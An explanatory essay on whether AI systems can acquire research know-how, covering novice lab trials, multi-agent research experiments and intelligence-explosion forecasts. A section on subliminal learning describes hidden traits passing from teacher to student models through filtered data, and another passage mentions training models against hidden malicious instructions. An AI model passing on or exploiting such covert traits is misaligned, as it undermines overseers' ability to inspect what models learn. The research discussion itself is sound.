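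The models also answered without discussing the proposals with a colleague, while the people who gave the preferred answers had done so. More thinking helped Fable, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right. A low score on this test may therefore mean that a model lacks the researchers' taste, reads proposals carelessly, or has a different opinion.

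Experts' preferences have their own biases. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own recent papers. They preferred ideas that resembled theirs, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Language models' judgments agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A smaller model trained on those ratings did better, as did the models trained on citations, so some of the gap comes from a lack of information about a community's preferences. It remains an open question whether models should learn those preferences.

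Evans also found that no model proposed a null hypothesis (the idea that an expected effect does not exist) unless asked to. Human scientists proposed them more freely. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's preference. A researcher who never considers that an effect might not exist may spend months explaining noise.

### Novices in the laboratory

None of these tests required hands-on work. Evidence about that comes mainly from studies in which people did the work with advice from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half of the novices could use language models and the other half had the internet. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. The organisers registered their plan before the trial began, which makes it harder to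 pick out a flattering result afterwards.

The trial did not show that the models made the novices more successful. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. In one case, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. The trial's result is therefore not good evidence that the novices lacked tacit knowledge that no text could give them.

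So the models were missing some ordinary, explicit knowledge as well. We can't tell from the trial how much correct advice would have helped the novices, because they often didn't get any. If the trial were repeated with newer models, they might do better, and it might be clearer which difficulties remain when the advice is correct.

Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the models'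 full capability.

That loss could be worse in a laboratory. A written problem contains the details that its author thought relevant. A novice at a bench has to notice those details, describe them to the model and carry out the answer by hand. This is another example of Collins's mismatched salience, because the model is in the position of an expert who can't see the room. Questions based on published figures can also make the work look tidier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test built from 100 routine tasks with raw data, because everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

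A trial with novices measures how well a model can pass on know-how to a beginner. A model working with experienced technicians or a well-designed robot might achieve much more, as the yeast experiments at Chalmers suggest.

### Which skills have the tests found?

| Part of research know-how | Current evidence |
|---|---|
| Choosing experiments in AI research with a fast, reliable score | Present, at about the level of the best of a few experts or above it |
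| Designing a study for a given question | Present on paper in one branch of political science; nobody has carried out the designs |
| Interpreting earlier experiments | Mostly present in laboratory records |
| Choosing the next laboratory experiment | Partial, judged by what laboratories decided |
| Telling a real improvement from noise | Partial, and weaker than in the strongest experts |
| Finding a way to measure progress | Partial, and better in newer models |
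| Choosing important problems | Partial at best, with no standard that experts reliably share |
| Inventing methods in short AI projects | Not observed, in models or in experts |
| Laboratory skill with the hands | Untested in AI systems; advice from 2025 models did not clearly help novices |
| Finding faults in large training runs | Untested here |
| Learning one group's ways over months | Untested here |

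TasteVal doesn't test fault-finding, which is an important omission. The coder deals with bugs, so the researcher never has to work out whether a disappointing score comes from a bad idea or broken software. Knowing how to tell the two apart in the middle of an expensive run was the SmolLM3 team's most valuable know-how. A model that handled its own code would at least face the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its compute multiplier was 0.80, practically the same as the 0.84 it got with a separate coder. But those experiments were still too small to produce a fault that appears only when hundreds of processors work together.

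The tests also can't separate undocumented know-how from what is already in published work. Jaffe and Sherburn made sure that no solutions to their tasks were online, so Opus 5.5 could not have copied an answer. But it could still have put together good experiments from thousands of published ones without acquiring any unwritten know-how. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the experiments done, but it does matter for predicting how the model would do in a new field with few papers, where most of the available know-how is researchers' unwritten judgement.

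## Do many copies of an AI learn faster than one?

A research group has to hire or train each new expert, and weapons designers say full training takes ten years. A company can duplicate a model by copying its weights, which also copies any know-how in them that nobody could explain. A thousand copies might therefore acquire know-how much faster than one, as long as they learn different things and can combine what they learn.

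### Pooling experience

Copies of a model can combine know-how they learned separately more directly than people can, since people have to work together to do it. In large-scale reinforcement learning, many copies attempt tasks at the same time. The training program averages the weight changes computed from their attempts, applies the average to one set of weights, and sends the new weights to every copy.

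Averaging makes each step more reliable. If the suggestions vary randomly around the right change, the average of 1,000 of them is typically about 32 times closer to it than a single suggestion, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of suggestions. But together they still produce only one step, and the copies can't work out the next one until they have the new weights, so 1,000 copies don't learn 1,000 times as fast.

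The copies also have to start each round from the same weights. After months of training on different projects, their weights differ so much that averaging them could damage what each copy has learned. A developer can instead use distillation, which trains one model on the work of all the others. That model can learn from the text the copies write or from the probabilities they give to each possible next word, which carry more information. If a copy gives one word a 60% chance and another 30%, its text shows only the word it chose, but the probabilities show both. Distillation can pass on some research skill. The small model trained in Scientist World made about two-thirds of its improvement by imitating stronger models.

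Combining lessons can also distort them. Suppose one copy finds that a higher learning rate (how far training moves the weights at each step) helps a small model, and another finds that it ruins a large one. If their records omit model size, an AI trained on both may learn a compromise that is wrong for both models.

### Traits that nobody mentioned

Distillation can pass on traits unrelated to the training text, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers test for it. They tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers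 cats, although this training used only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to have started from the same weights. Whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training the student to produce those numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student comes to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

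In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on small models whose training history is public. They counted a run as a transfer if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any of the comparison students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
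| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start therefore makes the effect far stronger, but the effect can occur without one. The teacher seems to pass on part of the preference through how often it uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random lists that had the same number frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

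The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in 13% without them, not far above the original 9%. They saw the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a different model, so whether the effect requires LoRA remains in dispute.

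A preference for wolves is much simpler than research know-how. These experiments show that a model can pick up an unstated trait, but not that it could learn to read a loss curve from lists of numbers. To pass on a skill, a developer would do better to train the student on the teacher's work at the task itself. The experiments raise more concern about faults, because the preference passed to the student even though the researchers had filtered the data. A teacher that trusts noisy results too readily might pass on that habit in the same way, and inspecting the training text might not reveal it.

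### When each result decides the next trial

Some learning can't be divided among copies, because each result determines what to try next. A standard formula from computer design, Amdahl's law, gives the effect on total time:

T(N) = T(1) × [(1 − p) + p/N]

Here T(1) is the time one copy needs, T(N) is the time N copies need, and p is the share of the learning that the copies can divide among themselves. Suppose a skill takes one copy 1,000 days to learn. If p is 0.9, 100 days of the work must happen in sequence. A thousand copies finish the other 900 days' work in less than a day, so the total is about 101 days, roughly a tenfold speed-up. If p is 0.99, the total is about 11 days.

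| Share that copies can divide | Speed-up with 10 copies | With 1,000 | With 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Going from a thousand copies to a million hardly helps in any row. Nobody has measured p for research know-how, and once there are a few hundred copies, whether p is 0.9 or 0.99 matters more than the number of copies. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same rule to science as a whole and finds that if AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 1.65 times as fast.

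The formula assumes that copies never repeat each other's work, which is optimistic because copies of one model tend to propose similar experiments and have the same blind spots. A thousand copies of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would probably all fail to rerun experiments with a new random seed. A mixed group of people is more likely to include someone like Checkhov, who would rerun them.

Copies also have to share computing power. If a thousand copies each tested an idea in a training run the size of SmolLM3's, they would need 384,000 processors to run all the tests at once. With far fewer processors, many copies would have to wait a long time.

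### A ceiling on useful researchers

Economists' models of research usually allow for some duplicated effort. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) amounts to

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where R is research effort, A is the level of AI technology, β reflects how much harder each improvement is than the last, λ reflects the loss from duplication, and δ is a constant. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times the effort would give ten times the progress, and a million times the effort a thousand times the progress. There would be no limit.

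Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks there must be one. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell's main equation, which the article states in words, is

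effective research inputs = the smaller of (raw research inputs, parallelisation technology).

Parallelisation technology is whatever lets researchers divide their work, do it simultaneously and combine the results, such as a good simulator or a system for coordinating agents. Bounded parallelisability is the idea that this technology limits how many agents can usefully work at once. If a laboratory can usefully coordinate only 1,000 agents, adding another 99,000 achieves nothing until its coordination improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats the lack of such a limit in the standard models as a by-product of their simple equations.

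Progress after AI automates research therefore depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard forecasts are unaffected. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

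Trammell doesn't estimate the ceiling or how fast it rises, and says researchers have barely studied the question. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them.

Copies may face a higher ceiling than people for several reasons. Trammell points out that new copies can share code and experiment logs without years of education, which could produce a large one-off jump. Each copy could also acquire better research taste, which speeds up progress without adding researchers. Copies of today's models think too much alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But developers could eventually train copies to differ more than people do. Some of the diminishing returns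 in human research may also come from hiring less able people as a field grows, which doesn't happen with copies. A company that reached the ceiling could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which would shorten the thinking between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

Extra agents probably become gradually less useful rather than suddenly useless, as in the equation. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

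### Agents that share their results

Some experiments from 2026 come fairly close to that test. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, had up to eight agents work on 30 machine-learning competitions that people had already entered. Each agent had its own processor. In the main version, a central program stored every solution with its score, and the agents built on the best ones. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that each set-up would have beaten, with standard errors of about four points.

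| Set-up | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents, sharing solutions | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents, sharing solutions | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents, no sharing | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight agents, sharing, but scoring their own work | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Without sharing, eight agents did about as well as one. Four agents that shared did as well as eight. Sharing also helped little without reliable scores. When the agents chose their own tests, lucky results and faulty scoring code misled their search, and two more days of work brought no improvement.

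Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one to eight agents:

score = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1).

N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. After 24 hours, the formula gives 57 for one agent and 74 for eight. It gives 87 for 1,000 agents, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and the chosen formula approaches 100 as the number of agents grows.

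Under Amdahl's law, eight agents can never be more than eight times as fast as one. Eight agents beat that limit in one comparison, scoring 7.5 points higher in 18 hours than one agent did in 144 hours, with the same total processor time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that a single agent gets stuck improving a mediocre solution, while several agents explore more widely. So p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, depends on the method as well as the task, because the best way for one agent to learn something may not be the best way for a group.

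*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. Five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that shared notes completed 8.0% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five that worked alone. Matching the team would have taken 33 agents working separately. In one game, all 64 lone attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Communication did not help when the agents had little computing power to use. On programming tasks where agents couldn't tell which partial solution was better, two that communicated did no better than two that didn't.

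### How large should a team be?

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing 100 agents on tasks such as speeding up code for AI processors and writing computer-checked proofs. A scoring program checked every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two.

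Their explanation is that the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N),

where μ is the average score of an attempt and σ is its standard deviation. Sharing raises μ. Having many separate attempts raises N, but its benefit grows very slowly. On one task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best of 100 agents should be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 82. The best of ten teams should be about 1.5 above, or 92. A single team of 100 gets no benefit from variation at all, because it is one attempt.

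Agents on large teams also converge on the same solutions. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. A single team of 100 agents scored lower than one of 64 on all four tasks, although the researchers ran teams of these sizes only a few times. Teams did worse with one agent in charge, because the others had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building software used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents.

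The benefit of using several agents also depends on what they tell each other. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of four agents write faster code for AI processors. Sharing experience improved the result in five of seven comparisons, but in one of the other two the code ran 31% slower than when the agents worked separately. Zhou and colleagues warn that a finding can mislead other agents if it is shared without the conditions under which it held. Groups whose agents shared experience and had different specialities did best in all seven comparisons. Each comparison rests on a single run, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

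The result closest to Trammell's proposed test is less encouraging. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks but brought no gain on the fourth, which was research on training a small language model.

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a group solves one problem. The group ends with a good solution and a store of notes, but the model's weights are unchanged. Zhou and colleagues built a system that revises its agents' instructions after each project, but they did not measure whether the revisions improved the next project. So the evidence that many agents search better than one is much stronger than the evidence that they acquire lasting know-how faster.

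### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest example so far is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once to find the proof. It came 88 hours after the first agents started, and a model took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

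OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that the breakdown could never happen and others to prove that it could. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then collected the most useful insights from each and passed them on. This setup resembles the separate teams that did well in Wang and colleagues' experiments, although OpenAI's successful group was a hundred times larger than the largest in those experiments.

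Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. OpenAI had started the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so, like the laser builders, it had some reason to believe that success was possible. The rumours turned out to concern work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

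If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of work in total. That total doesn't show how much faster copying made the system, because OpenAI reports no attempt with a smaller group and switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model along the way.

The problem also suited a large group unusually well. One correct proof was enough, however many attempts failed, and Lean could confirm it without an experiment. Agents could check each other's arguments by reasoning through them. In laboratory work, an agent may have to repeat a colleague's experiment to find out whether a promising result is real, and a thousand agents that don't check may all build on the same mistake.

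Ten thousand copies of the Chalmers system would still have to wait for each batch of yeast to grow. Some delays in laboratory science also come from outside the experiment. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for research on people and animals, legal agreements between universities, and access to protected genetic data, each of which can take many months. AI research has fewer such delays, but 10,000 copies would wait as long as one for a large training run to finish.

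## How much would missing know-how slow automated AI research?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at research, so that progress keeps speeding up on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips. This happens only if AI systems get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

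Missing know-how could delay the start of the loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. It could also slow the loop once it was running, because the systems would be working with methods that no person had used. Later, it could hold AI back when it moved into work such as law, medicine or manufacturing. People who expect a long delay at one of these points may expect hardly any at another.

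Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines all three possibilities. It treats know-how as something AI systems could learn from enough good training examples, and looks at where those examples would run short.

### Before the loop starts

Forethought counts the intelligence explosion as starting when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It thinks a shortage of data could delay this significantly. Developers have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates good research taste. If practice on one kind of task does little to improve performance on others, a company may have to record its researchers' screens or build practice problems for most parts of AI research.

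Building practice problems takes experts' time. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, makes them for several leading AI developers. Some of these problems train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and designing them requires people skilled at attacking AI systems. McIntyre told the news site Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

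Even so, models' experimental taste has improved quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest the rise they measured may be a by-product of models improving generally, since AI companies may not yet be training for taste directly. If so, developers may need fewer recordings of good judgement than Forethought fears, at least for the part of taste that TasteVal covers.

### The paradigm tax

Today's models have learned a great deal about the transformer, the design behind most language models. They learned it from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answered questions and programs, written by people who had used the design in all sorts of situations, rather than from the paper that introduced it.

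When an AI system invents a successor to the transformer, this kind of writing won't yet exist for the new method. A good human researcher could read a description, try a few experiments and soon get a feel for it. A system with poor sample efficiency would need far more experiments. Forethought therefore expects that AI systems could match people at using existing methods but fall behind them at using methods the systems invent. It calls the resources needed to close this gap a "paradigm tax".

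An AI that invents a method could write a report on it for the next model's training data, but a handful of reports would not replace millions of varied examples. The AI would also have to write tutorials and worked examples, which takes computing power, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. A company could instead work on better learning methods, or on models that learn more from their context window. It could also avoid the slowdown by staying with familiar methods, but it would miss some of the best new ones.

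Human researchers go through something similar when a technique is new, as the laser builders did. Copying a model also copies its mastery of a technique, but a successor with a different design can't simply reuse the old weights, so the know-how has to be relearned from examples.

### Running out of better teachers

Developers have improved their training data largely by bringing it closer to the best that people can do. They filter out bad text and pay specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best available human material. To improve the data beyond that ceiling, AI systems have to produce better examples than any they have seen.

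AlphaGo Zero did this by learning from its own search. A language model could similarly think for a long time about a problem and train on its best answer. It could also set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects these methods to work, but to take more resources than collecting what people already know, so progress would slow at the ceiling. But the slowdown may be small. Data quality is already close to the ceiling in many areas, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't have much effect.

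Research taste may be one of the harder kinds of know-how for AI systems to acquire, because checking a judgement about the design of a large model requires training that model. Thinking longer can improve the judgement but cannot confirm whether it is right.

### Why expect a delay and not a halt?

Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow every step of the explosion, but that each step would still be quicker than the last. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If missing data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

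The author would be surprised if the shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. This figure is a guess, and the article gives no calculation for it.

The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If it doubled at each step, so that the three improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought expects the handicap to stay steady because nobody will have written about any of the new methods, so each will be slowed by about the same factor. Better learning methods would eventually remove the handicap. A sceptic could reply that it will grow, because the first new methods will still resemble the transformer and human writing will help with them, but it will help less and less with later ones. Nobody has measured whether the handicap stays steady or grows.

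Forethought takes another threat more seriously, but classes it as a shortage of computing rather than data. Some improvements in AI software help only in larger models. If companies could not keep increasing the computing used for training, software progress might be about half as fast, and Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

### Skill needs problems to practise on

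Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but does not expect this to produce systems that are good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves in isolation to score higher and higher on tests without getting correspondingly better at real work.

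Reed's argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which seem to be good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. Developers still add many skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks that if training in one area reliably improved the others, AI companies would have shown it by now.

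For most work, there is also little record of the work itself to train on. Programming is an exception because people leave behind the code they wrote. What people write about running a company is mostly description and advice, and Reed compares training on it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. There is plenty of online strategy advice for the board game Dominion, but training a model to write convincing advice does not train it to win. Reed thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't help where the relevant data does not exist, but admits that the claim about the data that companies have is partly a guess.

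Simulations could supply practice, but someone has to know whether a simulation rewards the right thing. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An isolated AI system would have only the graders. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that isn't on sale yet, and the customers may not know themselves. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and it is close to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

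This reasoning is strongest for work that depends on other people and weakest for AI research itself, because an AI company has real research problems in-house. As Forethought notes, the company can watch its systems fail at these problems, ask its own experts what went wrong, and build new training tasks that address those failures.

Transformer reports that Reed nevertheless expects a shortage of data to slow the automation of AI research too. Research involves coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips, and much of the know-how is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, a company would need months of recordings to begin, its first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such delays would add up to several years. Chip-making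 matters less to the dispute than the other examples, since a software intelligence explosion by definition doesn't need new chips. Keeping a cluster running does matter, and the SmolLM3 team's trouble with its training software shows how specific this know-how can be.

### Can AI learn to learn inside a data centre?

Forethought claims that an AI system would be able to learn quickly how to run a factory once it was in one, even if it didn't know how when it left the data centre. The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method used to train it. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but AlphaZero used one learning method to master both. Engineers developed the transformer for text and then found that it also worked for images, sound and controlling robots. The human capacity to learn evolved among hunters, but people can also use it to learn algebra.

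A company could also test for this kind of transfer during development. Forethought suggests developing a learning method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on something unfamiliar, such as an online fantasy game, specialised accounting software or a government's computer systems. Researchers would keep the methods that worked. Forethought thinks a method that worked on such different digital tasks would very probably work on physical ones too.

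Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without real problems to test it on, which evolution had in abundance. Chess and Go, two of Forethought's examples, are unusually easy to score, so success at them is weak evidence that a system could learn a job where people disagree about what good work is. The transformer's success with images shows that a design can transfer, but models built on it still needed a great many images. The human example is harder for Reed to answer, because people learn algebra even though nothing in evolution prepared them for it.

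Both sides cite driving. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that far more efficient learning is clearly possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that the driverless-car company Waymo needed. But the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Sceptics cite a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They note that AlphaZero learned chess in hours, while self-driving cars took decades because safety limits how quickly developers can try each new version on the road.

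According to Transformer, both sides think AI needs new discoveries before it can learn as well as people do. One side expects automated research to produce these discoveries quickly, so that AI could start transforming the world within months of beginning to improve itself. The other side expects this to take five years, twenty, or more.

### How long would the recordings take?

Both sides also accept that AI will need some data from the real world. How long it takes to gather can be worked out roughly from

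waiting time = years a person needs × how many times more experience the AI needs ÷ number of experts recorded.

Suppose a person needs five years to learn a job, and a company records 1,000 experts doing it.

| Experience the AI needs, compared with a person | Total experience | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 years | Under 2 days |
| 100 times as much | 500 years | Half a year |
| 10,000 times as much | 50,000 years | 50 years |
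| 1,000,000 times as much | 5 million years | 5,000 years |

The last row uses Patel's estimate of how models compare with people during training. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people wearing cameras and recording their screens would supply about 300 years of experience in four months. If a job takes a person five years to learn, that is enough for a system that needs about 60 times as much experience as a person, but not for one that needs 100 times as much. Whether gathering data takes days or lifetimes depends almost entirely on sample efficiency, so Forethought emphasizes improving sample efficiency during the explosion, when the work can be done on computers.

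Hiring more experts shortens the wait, but some fields have fewer than 1,000. If only about fifty people have a skill, as with American nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s, the wait would be ten years for a system that needs 100 times a person's experience.

The formula is too favorable to the AI in two ways. It counts an hour of watching as equal to an hour of practice, although recordings often leave out why people did what they did. It also ignores that recording 1,000 experts for two days each would capture no project from beginning to end. If part of the skill is knowing how a choice will look a year later, learning it would require at least a year of recording, unless the company can obtain old records.

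Businesses may also refuse to share what their staff know, because that knowledge often sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to get around this by paying well, or by training a version of the system that only that business can use. It guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

### Research taste in the forecasts

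Forecasters who model an intelligence explosion have to put a number on taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It divides the future into a period when AI takes over coding, a period when its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, and a period when it improves itself without people. Throughout,

research effort = research taste × experiments run in a given time.

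A company can't run many more experiments without more chips, so once AI does the coding, taste is the main thing that can keep improving. The group uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. With computing held fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

S^(m − β),

where m is the number of times taste doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, and β is a measure of how much harder further improvements become. If m is 1.5 and β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 29% less time than the one before. If m is only 0.5, each takes about 41% longer, and the explosion fizzles out unless something else speeds it up.

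The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, so it doesn't include data shortages separately. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his own median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for data shortages. About three months after publishing the model, the group had moved towards shorter timelines.

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast taste improves, but Jaffe and Sherburn measured it. They compared the compute multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and found that since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. They then ran 10,000 simulations with the August 2026 settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's creators, changing only this rate to the one they had measured.

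| | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points for taste to double | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best people at nearly all mental work, by twice the gap between those people and a typical professional.

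Jaffe and Sherburn describe the result as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend since December 2025 will continue, although the multiplier previously took 15.7 points to double, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumes. It also assumes that taste improves as fast in leading AI companies' huge experiments as in tests on a single processor, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, are improving just as quickly. On SnyderBench, models' study designs improved much more than the importance of their questions, which gives some reason to doubt the last assumption.

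The measurement is also too imprecise to rely on alone. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original guess of about 8. The jump from 51% to 88% shows how sensitive the forecast is to how fast taste improves, but the data don't rule out a much smaller change.

### When does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or more computing for training. Their condition is

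return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. It is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 describes how strongly ECI scores respond to efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, which means an AI system 4.5 points better than the last has to double the amount of research done.

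Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the current effect of each point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. That AI scored 16 points higher than a model that had probably helped little, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, compounded. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement would raise research effort by only about half. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but also that the effect per point has been growing.

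They leave research taste to future work, apart from noting that a lack of it could keep people in the loop and create a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn add it by treating better taste as a way to get more out of each hour of experimental computing. Their measurement implies a gain of about 0.151 per point, so the condition becomes roughly

γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.151 × share on experiments > 0.154.

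Here γ is the gain in the value of AI researchers' work per point, which Cunningham and colleagues put at between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.2, a company with no human researchers that divides its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments gets 0.176, and the loop sustains itself. A second company that spends a third each on people, AI researchers and experiments gets 0.117, and the loop doesn't sustain itself. Even with γ at 0.3, the second company only reaches 0.150.

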